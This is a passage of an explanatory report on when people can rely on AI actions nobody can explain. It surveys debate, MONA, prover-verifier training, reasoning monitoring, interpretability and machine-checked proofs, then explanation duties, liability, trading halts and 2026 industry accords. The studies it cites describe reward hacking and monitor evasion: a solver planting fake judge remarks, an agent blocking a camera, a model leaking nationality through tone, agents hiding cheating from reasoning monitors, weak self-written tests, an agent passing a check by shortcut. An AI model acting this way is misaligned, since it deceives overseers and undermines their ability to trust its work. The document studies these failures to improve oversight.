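Good results can be reason enough to rely on a drug that no one can explain, if researchers meet the conditions that make trials trustworthy. The demands grow after approval because many more people take the drug, and a harm too rare for the trials to detect can still injure thousands of them. Regulators need to keep counting harms, and they need someone other than the manufacturer to judge the most important cases.

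A trading rule can pass or fail depending on how a firm uses it. If a rule earns $1,000 a day more than the best rule anyone can explain, but could lose $10 million on a bad day, the formula requires 30,000 clean trading days, or about 119 years. If the firm can reliably limit the loss to $100,000, 300 days are enough. But the limit has to work when markets are falling, and in a crash like that of 2010, an order to sell at any price could make the loss far worse. The firm should also expect the record to become less useful as other traders notice the rule and respond to it.

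A one-off military plan meets none of these conditions. A good record in exercises helps, but those exercises tested other plans against other opponents. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that armed forces should not use opaque systems unless they clearly bring an improvement, such as better outcomes. They would allow a commander to use one when she would otherwise face more decisions than she could handle well, preferably within strict limits on where, when and against what it can act.

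A record of good results comes much closer to being reason enough when a system only intercepts incoming missiles. An army can test the system thousands of times, and someone other than its maker can count the hits. But the enemy can study it too, and may build a missile that the system fails to recognise.

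## Which technical methods would let people check such actions, and what do they cost?

A one-off military plan has no track record of its own, so a commander who wants good reason to accept it has to examine the plan itself. Researchers have developed several methods that could help. Some have the AI system explain its proposal, or have another system look for flaws in it. Others train the system to propose only what people can judge, or let people inspect how it reached its conclusion.

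A method that makes proposals easier to check can also make them worse. Its *legibility cost* is the performance given up to make a system's actions or reasoning easier for people to check. Under competitive pressure, whether anyone uses the method may depend on this cost.

### Explanations from the system itself

The simplest method is to ask the system why it proposes an action. But a system rewarded for approval will withhold any explanation that lowers approval. In the earlier example, a full explanation added a 3-point bonus but cut a flawed action's own score from 8 to 2.

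Saunders proposes that the overseer instead score the action before reading the explanation, using everything it has learned from earlier explanations, and give the bonus only for information it didn't already have. The flawed action now earns 8 + 3 = 11 with an explanation and 8 without one. Next time, the overseer recognises the flaw, so the same action earns 2 and the same explanation earns nothing. The system is therefore rewarded for exposing each trick once, and then has no reason to use it again.

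This could reveal side content that the system can describe well enough for the overseer to recognise it in other cases. But each kind of explanation earns a reward only once, which makes explaining harder to learn. A system might also learn a trick long before it learns to explain it, and nobody could detect the trick in the meantime. Since the overseer has to reward a flawed action at least once, the scheme suits practice tasks better than real decisions.

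Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes punishment instead. Suppose a plagiarised report earns 8 points, and the overseer can compare it with only a few books from a huge library, which gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the source. With a penalty of 8,000 points, plagiarism loses points on average. The method requires only a check with some chance of exposing the deception, however small, and a system that accounts for the penalty.

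The penalty can also deter good work. To avoid resembling some book it hasn't read, a system may write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because far more books discuss Shakespeare. The penalty also gives the system an incentive to choose actions whose faults, if any, would be hard to find. Saunders proposes both schemes but has no experiments showing how much they would reduce performance.

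### Debate between systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker system decides which one is right. If one system hides a mistake, the other can win by pointing it out.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people across five experiments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the subject. Participants then read a debate between two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

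With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single system argued for one answer and participants could question it, accuracy didn't improve. Debate evidently helped people correct mistakes, but it didn't make them reliable judges, since a coin toss would have been right 50% of the time. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

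AI judges gained less. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance. Training may require millions of arguments, more than people can read, so AI would have to judge many of them.

Judges can also respond to how an argument sounds. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to stick in the reader's mind. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to tell which tricks worked.

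Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average trick is probably less effective than the ones in those debates. However, training a debater to win also selects for tricks that sway judges.

Debate can help when the judge has a good critic and uses it well. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had AI judges assess stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic made the judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones and lowered the rate at which they accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points.

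In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. The judge also tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both problems before relying on debate, though five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit, which would reduce the computation needed.

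#### What debate does to training

Those experiments tested debate on models that had already been trained. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a Google model on mathematics problems. One copy of the model, the solver, wrote a solution, and another copy, the critic, attacked it. A weaker model then judged the solution eight times. If it accepted the solution six times, for example, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

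Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting remarks written as if they came from the judge. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge stayed about as accurate as before and the solver kept its gains.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
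| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore performed 2.6 points worse than training on the correct answers, but 2.1 points better than the judge alone. The fairer comparison is with the judge alone, because nobody would need debate if they already had the answers. By that comparison, making the model's reasoning legible did not reduce performance here, but training took longer and used more computing, partly because the model had to learn both roles.

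The critic also had a word limit. In early trials without one, it won almost every debate by writing at great length, which impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will normally learn to fool the judge unless something restrains them. A limit of 150 words or fewer worked, but it could leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle problem.

Whether debate reveals side content depends on the question the judge must answer. In this experiment, the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct, so a critic gained little by exposing bad reasoning that led to a correct answer. The judge of a factory design would have to decide whether it contains anything harmful, and researchers have no answer key for testing how well debate handles such a question. A critic must also notice the harm, and two copies of one model could both miss it, just as different Go programs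 shared a weakness.

### Training on approval in advance

Approval in advance tries to stop training from rewarding plans that depend on hidden harm, without requiring anyone to find that harm. Christiano suggested the general idea, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned it into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*), and tested it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. The system learns to maximise

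reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

where γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes distant rewards count for less. An action that looks pointless can therefore earn a lot of credit if it leads to high rewards ten steps later. MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's opinion:

reward now + approval now

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the outcome. The system can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see at each step why it is worthwhile.

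In one of the experiments, an agent on a small simulated grid earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 points for each step. A camera pointed at the hole ended the task when it detected a block falling in. The grid had two blocks, so the agent could use one to obstruct the camera's view and then push both into the hole.

Suppose the honest route takes 5 steps and earns 0.95 points, while the dishonest one takes 20 steps and earns 1.80. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first push towards the camera with some of the 1.80, so the agent learns to block it. Under MONA, the reward for that push consists only of the step penalty and any approval it gets. The researchers based approval on a plan that put one block straight into the hole, and the MONA agent did not learn to block the camera.

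#### Tests and loans

In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the task they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were so easy that bad code could pass them. It earned a high score, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. A model trained with MONA under the same scoring earned a lower score but wrote better code.

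A firm that looked only at the score would think MONA had made its system worse. It would measure a positive legibility cost even though its software had improved. Competition could therefore push firms away from MONA even when using it would not deprive them of anything they want.

In the third experiment, the model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers invented the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time.

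With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to pass on an applicant's nationality through its tone. For example, it described a Welsh woman's finances favourably but raised doubts about an English woman with identical finances. The monitor detected almost none of this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply, which showed that it was using the forbidden information. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

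Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on results. They let an unchanging copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the outcome as the approval. The hidden use of nationality returned, which supports Christiano's objection to approval by results.

#### What MONA misses and gives up

MONA removes the reward for harm that takes several steps to set up, but it does not reveal side content, and a single harmful action can still earn approval if the overseer misses the problem. In the programming task, the model could still have written code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. The overseer therefore has to divide the work into steps small enough to judge, which may be difficult if one step can do a lot of damage.

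The system may also have learned in some other way to deceive people. MONA gives it no new reason to deceive, but doesn't remove an existing tendency.

The main drawback, as with any approval in advance, is that it can block good plans whose merits the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues say that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible," to reach with MONA. They don't measure this loss, because in all three experiments the extra reward that ordinary training found came from cheating. The experiments show that MONA can block bad surprises, but they don't show how many good plans it would block in chip design or medicine.

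An overseer can reduce the loss by using better predictors. A company might ask a research team or a prediction market whether a step will help, and then approve steps its own managers don't understand. But traders might foresee that the hidden nationality will raise the lending model's score, and bet on it without saying why. The company would then reward the trick it wanted to prevent.

In January 2025, the researchers thought AI systems could still do only limited harm, so they advised developers not to use MONA yet unless even rare hidden failures would be intolerable. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face 18 months later.

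### Writing solutions that a weaker system can check

Prover-verifier training changes how a system presents its answers, whereas MONA limits which plans it learns. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a language model on school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy improved, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate.

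The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier. They asked the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", and rewarded it when the verifier accepted a correct solution from a helpful prover or a wrong one from a sneaky prover. They trained the verifier on both kinds of solution, then trained the prover against the improved verifier. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to mislead and the helpful solutions became easier for people to check. By the end, people could judge these solutions about as well as they had judged the model's solutions before any of this training.

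OpenAI, where the researchers worked, says the method achieved half the improvement that came from training for correctness alone. If correctness training had raised accuracy from 60% to 90%, this method would have raised it to about 75%. That is a lot of accuracy for a firm to give up for legibility when its rivals need only correct answers.

The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues had the model use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it, and they suspected that separating the two would help. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* does this by training one model to solve problems as accurately as possible and another to translate its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check.

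A translation is enough if the overseer only wants to know whether an answer is right, because a valid proof shows that it is, even if the system found the answer in some other way. But a translator could clearly argue that a factory design will meet its production target and, without saying anything false, leave out other things the design does.

The original method also needs problems with known answers for training, and the researchers tested it only on fairly easy mathematics. They hoped the training would also lead to clear writing on subjects without known answers, but did not test this.

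### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer can read it. This reasoning can reveal things the final proposal leaves out, such as a plan to deceive a scorer. METR's investigators used such reasoning to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

In July 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes argued that developers should try to preserve this source of evidence. On a hard task, a model has to use the text as working memory, so at least some of its reasoning has to appear in words that people can read. The group warned that this could easily change. Training that rewards only results does little to keep a model's notes readable, as the unintelligible mathematics solutions had already shown.

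A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete. In 2025, Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Written reasoning can therefore reveal a problem, but finding no problem in it is weak evidence that there isn't one.

Penalising a model for what its reasoning reveals can make that reasoning less useful to a monitor. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that a second model caught a coding agent cheating much more often when it read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. When they penalised the agent for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. In the loan experiment, the model similarly found a way to pass on nationality that the monitor didn't recognise, even though the monitor could read everything the model wrote.

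If a developer finds evidence of cheating and trains against it, the model may behave better or may only learn to hide the evidence. Farquhar and colleagues advise against combining a monitor's penalties with ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning unless the developer can tolerate hidden reasoning.

Preserving readable reasoning can also cost money. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A developer could get more readable reasoning by using a smaller model that thinks for longer in place of a larger one that performs equally well, but this would take more computing power.

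In September 2026, OpenAI reported that written reasoning had become less informative in its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. A firm that checks a model by reading its reasoning could therefore lose some of its ability to do so by upgrading. Staying with the older model would avoid this loss, but the firm would give up whatever the newer one does better.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can examine the numbers inside a model's network while it works, instead of reading what it writes. This can show whether the model's explanation matches what it did. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how a small version of Claude added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the total while another calculated its last digit, 5. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

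Here the network gave the right answer and a convincing explanation, but the explanation did not describe how it had reached the answer. An overseer who wants the actual rationale for an action needs a way to detect such mismatches. Inspecting the system's internals could also reveal side content that it never puts into words.

When the researchers published this work, the method was far from practical for large decisions such as military plans, which would involve vastly more computation than a sum. It gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Interpreting the results took a person several hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. The researchers also studied a simplified copy of the network, which could leave out part of what the original did.

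Inspecting a finished network doesn't reduce its performance and mainly requires experts' time. They may need to spend less time as AI systems take over the work, but someone will then have to check those systems' reports. If developers trained a model against whatever the inspection tools found, it might learn to keep the same information in a form that the tools miss, which could make later inspections unreliable.

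### Proofs that nobody has to follow

In mathematics, people can check some outputs without understanding them. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

Lean starts from a precise statement of the theorem and a small set of logical rules. It checks that each line of the proof follows from the rules, the definitions and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check doesn't depend on why anyone chose a particular step, and the person running it doesn't need to know. A proof can therefore establish its theorem even if it is a million lines long and no mathematician understands it.

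People still have to read the theorem's statement, because if someone defines a term wrongly, Lean may certify a theorem that is true but isn't the one they wanted. But checking a page of definitions is much easier than following a huge proof, and it is enough. A proof only has to establish its statement, so once Lean has accepted the proof and people have confirmed that the statement is the one they intended, nothing hidden in the steps can make the theorem false.

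The drawback of Lean is that someone has to write out every step, which mathematicians have often found slow. An AI system can do this without losing accuracy, because it can find a proof in whatever way works best and translate it into Lean afterward. Lean then accepts or rejects the translation, so it can't pass by being persuasive, as a translation written for a human judge might.

A plan is different because nobody can write down everything it should and shouldn't do. Suppose an AI system proposes a route for a supply convoy. A computer could prove that the trucks will arrive before dark if they keep to a certain speed and the bridges are open. The proof wouldn't show that the bridges are open. It also wouldn't show that the route avoids drawing fire onto a nearby village, unless someone had thought to require this and could define it precisely.

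A proof does not cover any requirement that people leave out. They can still prove useful limits, such as a maximum dose for a medical pump or a maximum loss for a trading program. These limits let them accept an action they can't explain, but rule out only the harms they have foreseen.

### How the methods compare

The costs in this table come from different tasks, so they don't show which method would be cheapest for a given decision.

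| Method | What someone checks | Could it reveal side content? | Legibility cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations from the system | The reasons it gives | Yes, if the system knows about the harm and has an incentive to disclose it | Unmeasured for Saunders's schemes; the penalty scheme may deter good work |
| Debate | The proposal and another system's objections | Yes, if a critic finds the harm and the judge recognises it | None against the same judge without a critic in one mathematics test, but slower training; 2.6 points against training on correct answers |
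| MONA | Whether each step looks useful in advance | No, but it removes the reward for harm set up over several steps | Lower measured scores in tests where the extra score came from cheating; loss of good surprises unmeasured |
| Prover-verifier training | Whether a written solution is correct | Only if it affects correctness | About half of the accuracy gain on school mathematics; a separate translator may reduce this |
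| Written reasoning | What the model writes while working | Yes, if the model writes it down | More computing for a smaller model that reasons longer; possibly giving up a newer model |
| Internal inspection | Activity inside the network | Yes, in principle, but it explained only about a quarter of prompts in one 2025 study | No loss of performance, but hours of expert work |
| Machine-checked proof | Whether each step follows and the statement is the intended one | Only where someone has stated a requirement that rules it out | No necessary loss of accuracy, but extra work to write the statement and proof |

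## Which laws and agreements would weaken the pressure?

A firm that pays for debate, MONA or hours of expert inspection bears the cost alone, and a rival that skips them can undercut it. Governments can change this, and so can rivals that agree to hold back together. Different measures change different parts of a firm's choice.

| Measure | What changes for the firm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid opaque actions | It can't use them lawfully | A proposed ban on weapons whose effects people can't predict or explain |
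| Require an explanation | Opaque actions cost more to use | Reasons for refusing credit |
| Make those responsible pay for harm | It bears more of the harm | Product liability, compulsory insurance |
| Limit the harm | A failure does less damage | Trading halts |
| Bind all rivals at once | It loses no customers by holding back | A treaty, or a law that covers a whole market |

These measures can work against each other. In the two-firm game, a firm gave up opaque actions once its share of the harm exceeded 5. A safety limit that halves the harm also halves that share, so the firm may use opaque actions more. That is a good outcome if the remaining harm is small, but not if the limit covers only the harms people foresaw.

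### Duties to explain

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Firms can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

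Another article of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of these decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in the case of a customer who had failed an automated credit check for a phone contract costing €10 a month. The company that made the assessment had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that the customer could understand which personal data it had used and how. Giving the customer a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be.

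Some governments want looser rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed clarifying that firms can use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in a 2025 law.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess borrowers or screen job applicants. Article 13 requires makers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 86 lets people who believe a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

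These duties will arrive later than planned. In 2026, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 86 relies on the same definition of high risk, so it will presumably have little effect before then.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act is poorly suited to AI agents because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after it goes on sale. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk category. The paper describes an Anthropic agent that ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Running a shop is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the owner of such an agent would normally owe nobody an explanation under these articles.

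US lenders already have a narrower duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or say how to get them. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, but under official guidance, it need not explain how or why they counted against the applicant. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving reasons. In November 2025, the bureau proposed to stop treating unintended discrimination as a breach of the Act, but did not propose removing the duty to give reasons.

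These laws cover only some of the actions that no one can explain. They mainly protect individuals, and much of what they require happens after the decision. A lender can truthfully tell an applicant that high card balances counted against her even if nobody knows what else affects its model's decisions. None of these laws requires a firm to explain a chip layout or a trading strategy, and the AI Act exempts military systems. Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring understanding before anyone acts.

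### When an audit works better than a simple model

A regulator could go further and allow only models that people can read. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) work out when such a rule is worth the loss of accuracy. They imagine a lender that builds a credit score and a regulator whose aims differ somewhat from the lender's, for example because it wants more equal approval rates or fewer loans that would fail in a recession.

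A regulator can't understand a lender's whole scoring model, only a summary that shows roughly how the score depends on a few variables. The regulator could require the lender to use a model as simple as that summary, or it could conduct what amounts to an audit and allow any model whose summary meets its requirements.

Let f be the score that the lender would choose and f<sub>P</sub> the score that the regulator would prefer. The summary contains variables x with weights b. If the two sides want different scores for the same borrowers, the regulator does better with the audit when

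smallest average of (f − f<sub>P</sub> − b·x)² < smallest average of (f<sub>P</sub> − b·x)²

The left side measures the part of their disagreement that the summary can't capture, and the right side measures the part of the regulator's preferred score that a simple model can't reproduce. Suppose the best simple model typically misses the preferred score by 6 points, which gives a squared error of 36. If the lender can hide a distortion of 2 points from an auditor, the squared error with the complex model is 4, so the regulator should allow the complex model. If the lender can hide 8 points, the squared error is 64 and the simple model is better.

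How much a lender can hide depends on what the auditor looks at. In an earlier version of the work, Blattner and colleagues describe a lender that earns extra fees from people with high card balances and therefore wants to overrate them. Suppose 30% of applicants have high balances, and the lender wants to favour them by 10 points. It can raise their scores by 7 and lower everyone else's by 3, which leaves the average unchanged.

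An auditor who compares applicants with high and low balances will find the 10-point distortion. Checking only the average score and the effect of past defaults will miss it if high balances are equally common among people with and without past defaults.

Blattner and colleagues tested these policies on about 300,000 US credit files with 518 variables. With no regulation, a complex model approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Forcing the lender to use a very simple model narrowed the gap by only 1 point and made its predictions considerably worse. A general audit of the complex model cut the gap to 0.9 points, and an audit aimed at differences between the groups almost eliminated it.

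This is good evidence against requiring every model to be simple, but weaker evidence against interpretable models in general, because the simple model here was a linear regression on a few variables. Rudin's work suggests that better interpretable models can often match complex ones on this kind of data. If so, the right side of the inequality is close to zero, and requiring such models has little downside.

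The targeted audit also worked because the regulator knew what to look for. A regulator may suspect racial disparities in lending, but often won't know what else an opaque factory design does besides meet its production target. Requiring a simpler design makes more sense when the possible harm is large and hard to describe in advance.

### Can a required reviewer do the job?

Many laws require a person to review an algorithm's decisions instead of restricting the algorithm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Twenty restrict decisions made by machines alone, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most of the evidence is against all three approaches.

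Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges often overrule algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk, but typically to detain people the algorithm would release. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Training reduces people's tendency to rely too much on machines but does not eliminate it.

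Explanations don't necessarily help either. In some experiments that Green cites, people trusted wrong recommendations more when an explanation came with them. In another experiment, people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting its mistakes. Reviewers also have a hard task. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it is more accurate than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its errors.

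Some evidence favors human review. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. People can also do better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's advice. Green would therefore put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify the choice in writing, show evidence that human review improves the decisions, and get approval through a public process.

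AI agents give reviewers more to check. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer was accurate enough to pass the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

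A person who reviewed only the number would have approved it, and the same method could give a badly wrong answer with different flies. But examining the method takes time. In another case Passi and Singh discuss, five agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

They say organisations that use agents should secure access to the records and a right to independent assessment before anything goes wrong. Reviewers would also need enough time and training, and the authority to halt an agent. Otherwise, they may take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

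Defenders of human review mostly accept that it often fails and try to identify what makes it work. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say that a reviewer must be able to change what happens, know enough about the situation, have control over their own actions and want to reduce the risk. They point to studies in which operators caught a machine's errors. In one promising method, the system offers a short list of answers that very probably includes the right one, and a person chooses from it. On some tasks, this is more accurate than either the person or the system alone.

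A law could make opaque AI decisions safer by requiring clear warning signs and a working way to stop the AI's actions. A reviewer who can't follow why an AI system runs a chemical plant in an unusual way may still know what pressure is dangerous and how to shut the plant down.

People also have to keep the skills they need to review AI decisions. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) proposes testing whether reviewers can overrule a system and having them practise without AI, as pilots practise flying without autopilot. Both take working time, so firms under competitive pressure have a reason to skip them unless their rivals must do them too.

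### Making someone pay for the harm

Liability laws let firms act on AI decisions that no one can explain, but make those responsible for any harm that results pay for it. The risk of having to pay gives firms a reason to look for possible harms themselves, so a regulator doesn't have to know in advance where the harms are.

The EU's new product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product. They apply to products that go on sale after 8 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the person shows that it is likely, so a maker can't count on opacity for protection. But the rules cover harms such as injury and damaged property, so they would not compensate drivers for high petrol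 prices. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI.

In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person usually has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Negligence law could be a weak deterrent once acting on unexplained AI decisions is common, because a firm can argue that it did what all its competitors do.

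Punishing bad results also creates a problem that Blattner and colleagues discuss. A lender's losses may rise because it built a reckless model or because a recession began, and a regulator who sees only the losses can't tell which. If the regulator punishes all large losses, honest lenders may protect themselves by refusing many people who would have repaid.

Liability also has little effect on a firm that can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose an opaque system has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm, an average of $5 million a year. A firm with $20 million in assets can't lose more than that, so it expects to pay only $200,000 a year. If the system adds $1 million to its annual profits, the firm will use it. A rival with $1 billion in assets would expect to pay the full $5 million a year, so it would refuse. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment proof"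 problem in 1986. Liability can therefore move dangerous work to small firms, or to subsidiaries that large firms set up with little money.

Compulsory insurance can correct this. An insurer that had to cover the whole $500 million would charge the small firm at least $5 million a year, making the system unprofitable. It might also charge lower premiums to firms that test their systems well. The United States requires the owners of nuclear power stations to buy private cover of about $500 million per site and to share the cost of larger accidents, up to a total of about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at other owners' stations.

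Insurers need to estimate the risk, though, and a new opaque action has no record to base an estimate on. Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard clauses they can use to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. If the law required insurance for opaque actions and nobody would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban on those actions.

### Stopping before anyone knows why

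A trading halt limits harm without requiring anyone to understand its cause. US exchanges stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. After the crash of 2010, regulators limited how far a single share's price can move from its recent average. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

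Trading halts suit a competitive market because everyone has to stop at once, so no trader loses business to a faster one by waiting. US exchanges halted the whole market four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time.

A badly designed trading halt can worsen a sell-off. In January 2016, China introduced halts that took effect when stocks fell by 5% and 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators then suspended the scheme. Many observers thought that traders had rushed to sell before the next halt stopped them from selling.

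This approach also works only when trouble is visible and the activity can safely stop. A falling share price is visible, but when petrol stations gradually stop undercutting each other, there is no sudden change to trigger a halt. And a commander can't safely pause a battle for 15 minutes to find out what her system is doing.

### Pricing software and weapons

Recent US laws on pricing software mostly restrict how competitors share it. Since January 2026, a California law has prohibited using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. The law defines such an algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. It also prohibits forcing another business to adopt prices that the algorithm recommends. New York has restricted landlords' use of software that coordinates rents.

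In November 2025, the US Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents. RealPage would have to stop using competitors' private data to set current rents, and any private data it used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. The settlement would restrict the software's data without requiring anyone to explain its recommendations.

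None of these measures clearly covers the kind of collusion seen in the pricing experiments. Those programs learned separately to keep prices high, without conspiring, and only needed to observe each other's prices. A regulator could instead test pricing software in a simulated market before firms use it, or watch for high margins where several competitors have adopted it. With either method, the regulator would look for the harm without needing a full explanation of the program.

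The clearest proposal to forbid opaque actions concerns weapons. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. More than 150 countries supported a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in late 2025, but the United States and Russia voted against it. By autumn 2026, more than a decade of talks had not produced a binding treaty.

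A 2023 US Defense Department policy required autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also called for realistic testing and for controls that trained operators can understand. The policy did not require a person to approve every strike, and the department checks its own compliance. Because the policy covers weapons, it would not necessarily apply to a system that recommends a battle plan for people to carry out.

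### The agreements of 2026

Much of the effort to restrain AI competitors in 2026 concerned the development of new models. An open letter, such as "Pacing the Frontier" in July, can show developers that they would have support if they slowed down, but it can't require them to slow down or give anyone the right to inspect their work.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it, but these promises don't bind the companies' customers. Within the two companies, the evaluators could cover AI actions that no one can explain if they examined whether staff understand the AI work they approve, as Bodkin and colleagues recommend.

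On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Associated Press reports at the time, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and if an auditor found that a company had ignored its own controls, no court could use the accord to make the company comply. The accord doesn't cover a bank that follows a model's advice on loans, or a developer that didn't sign.

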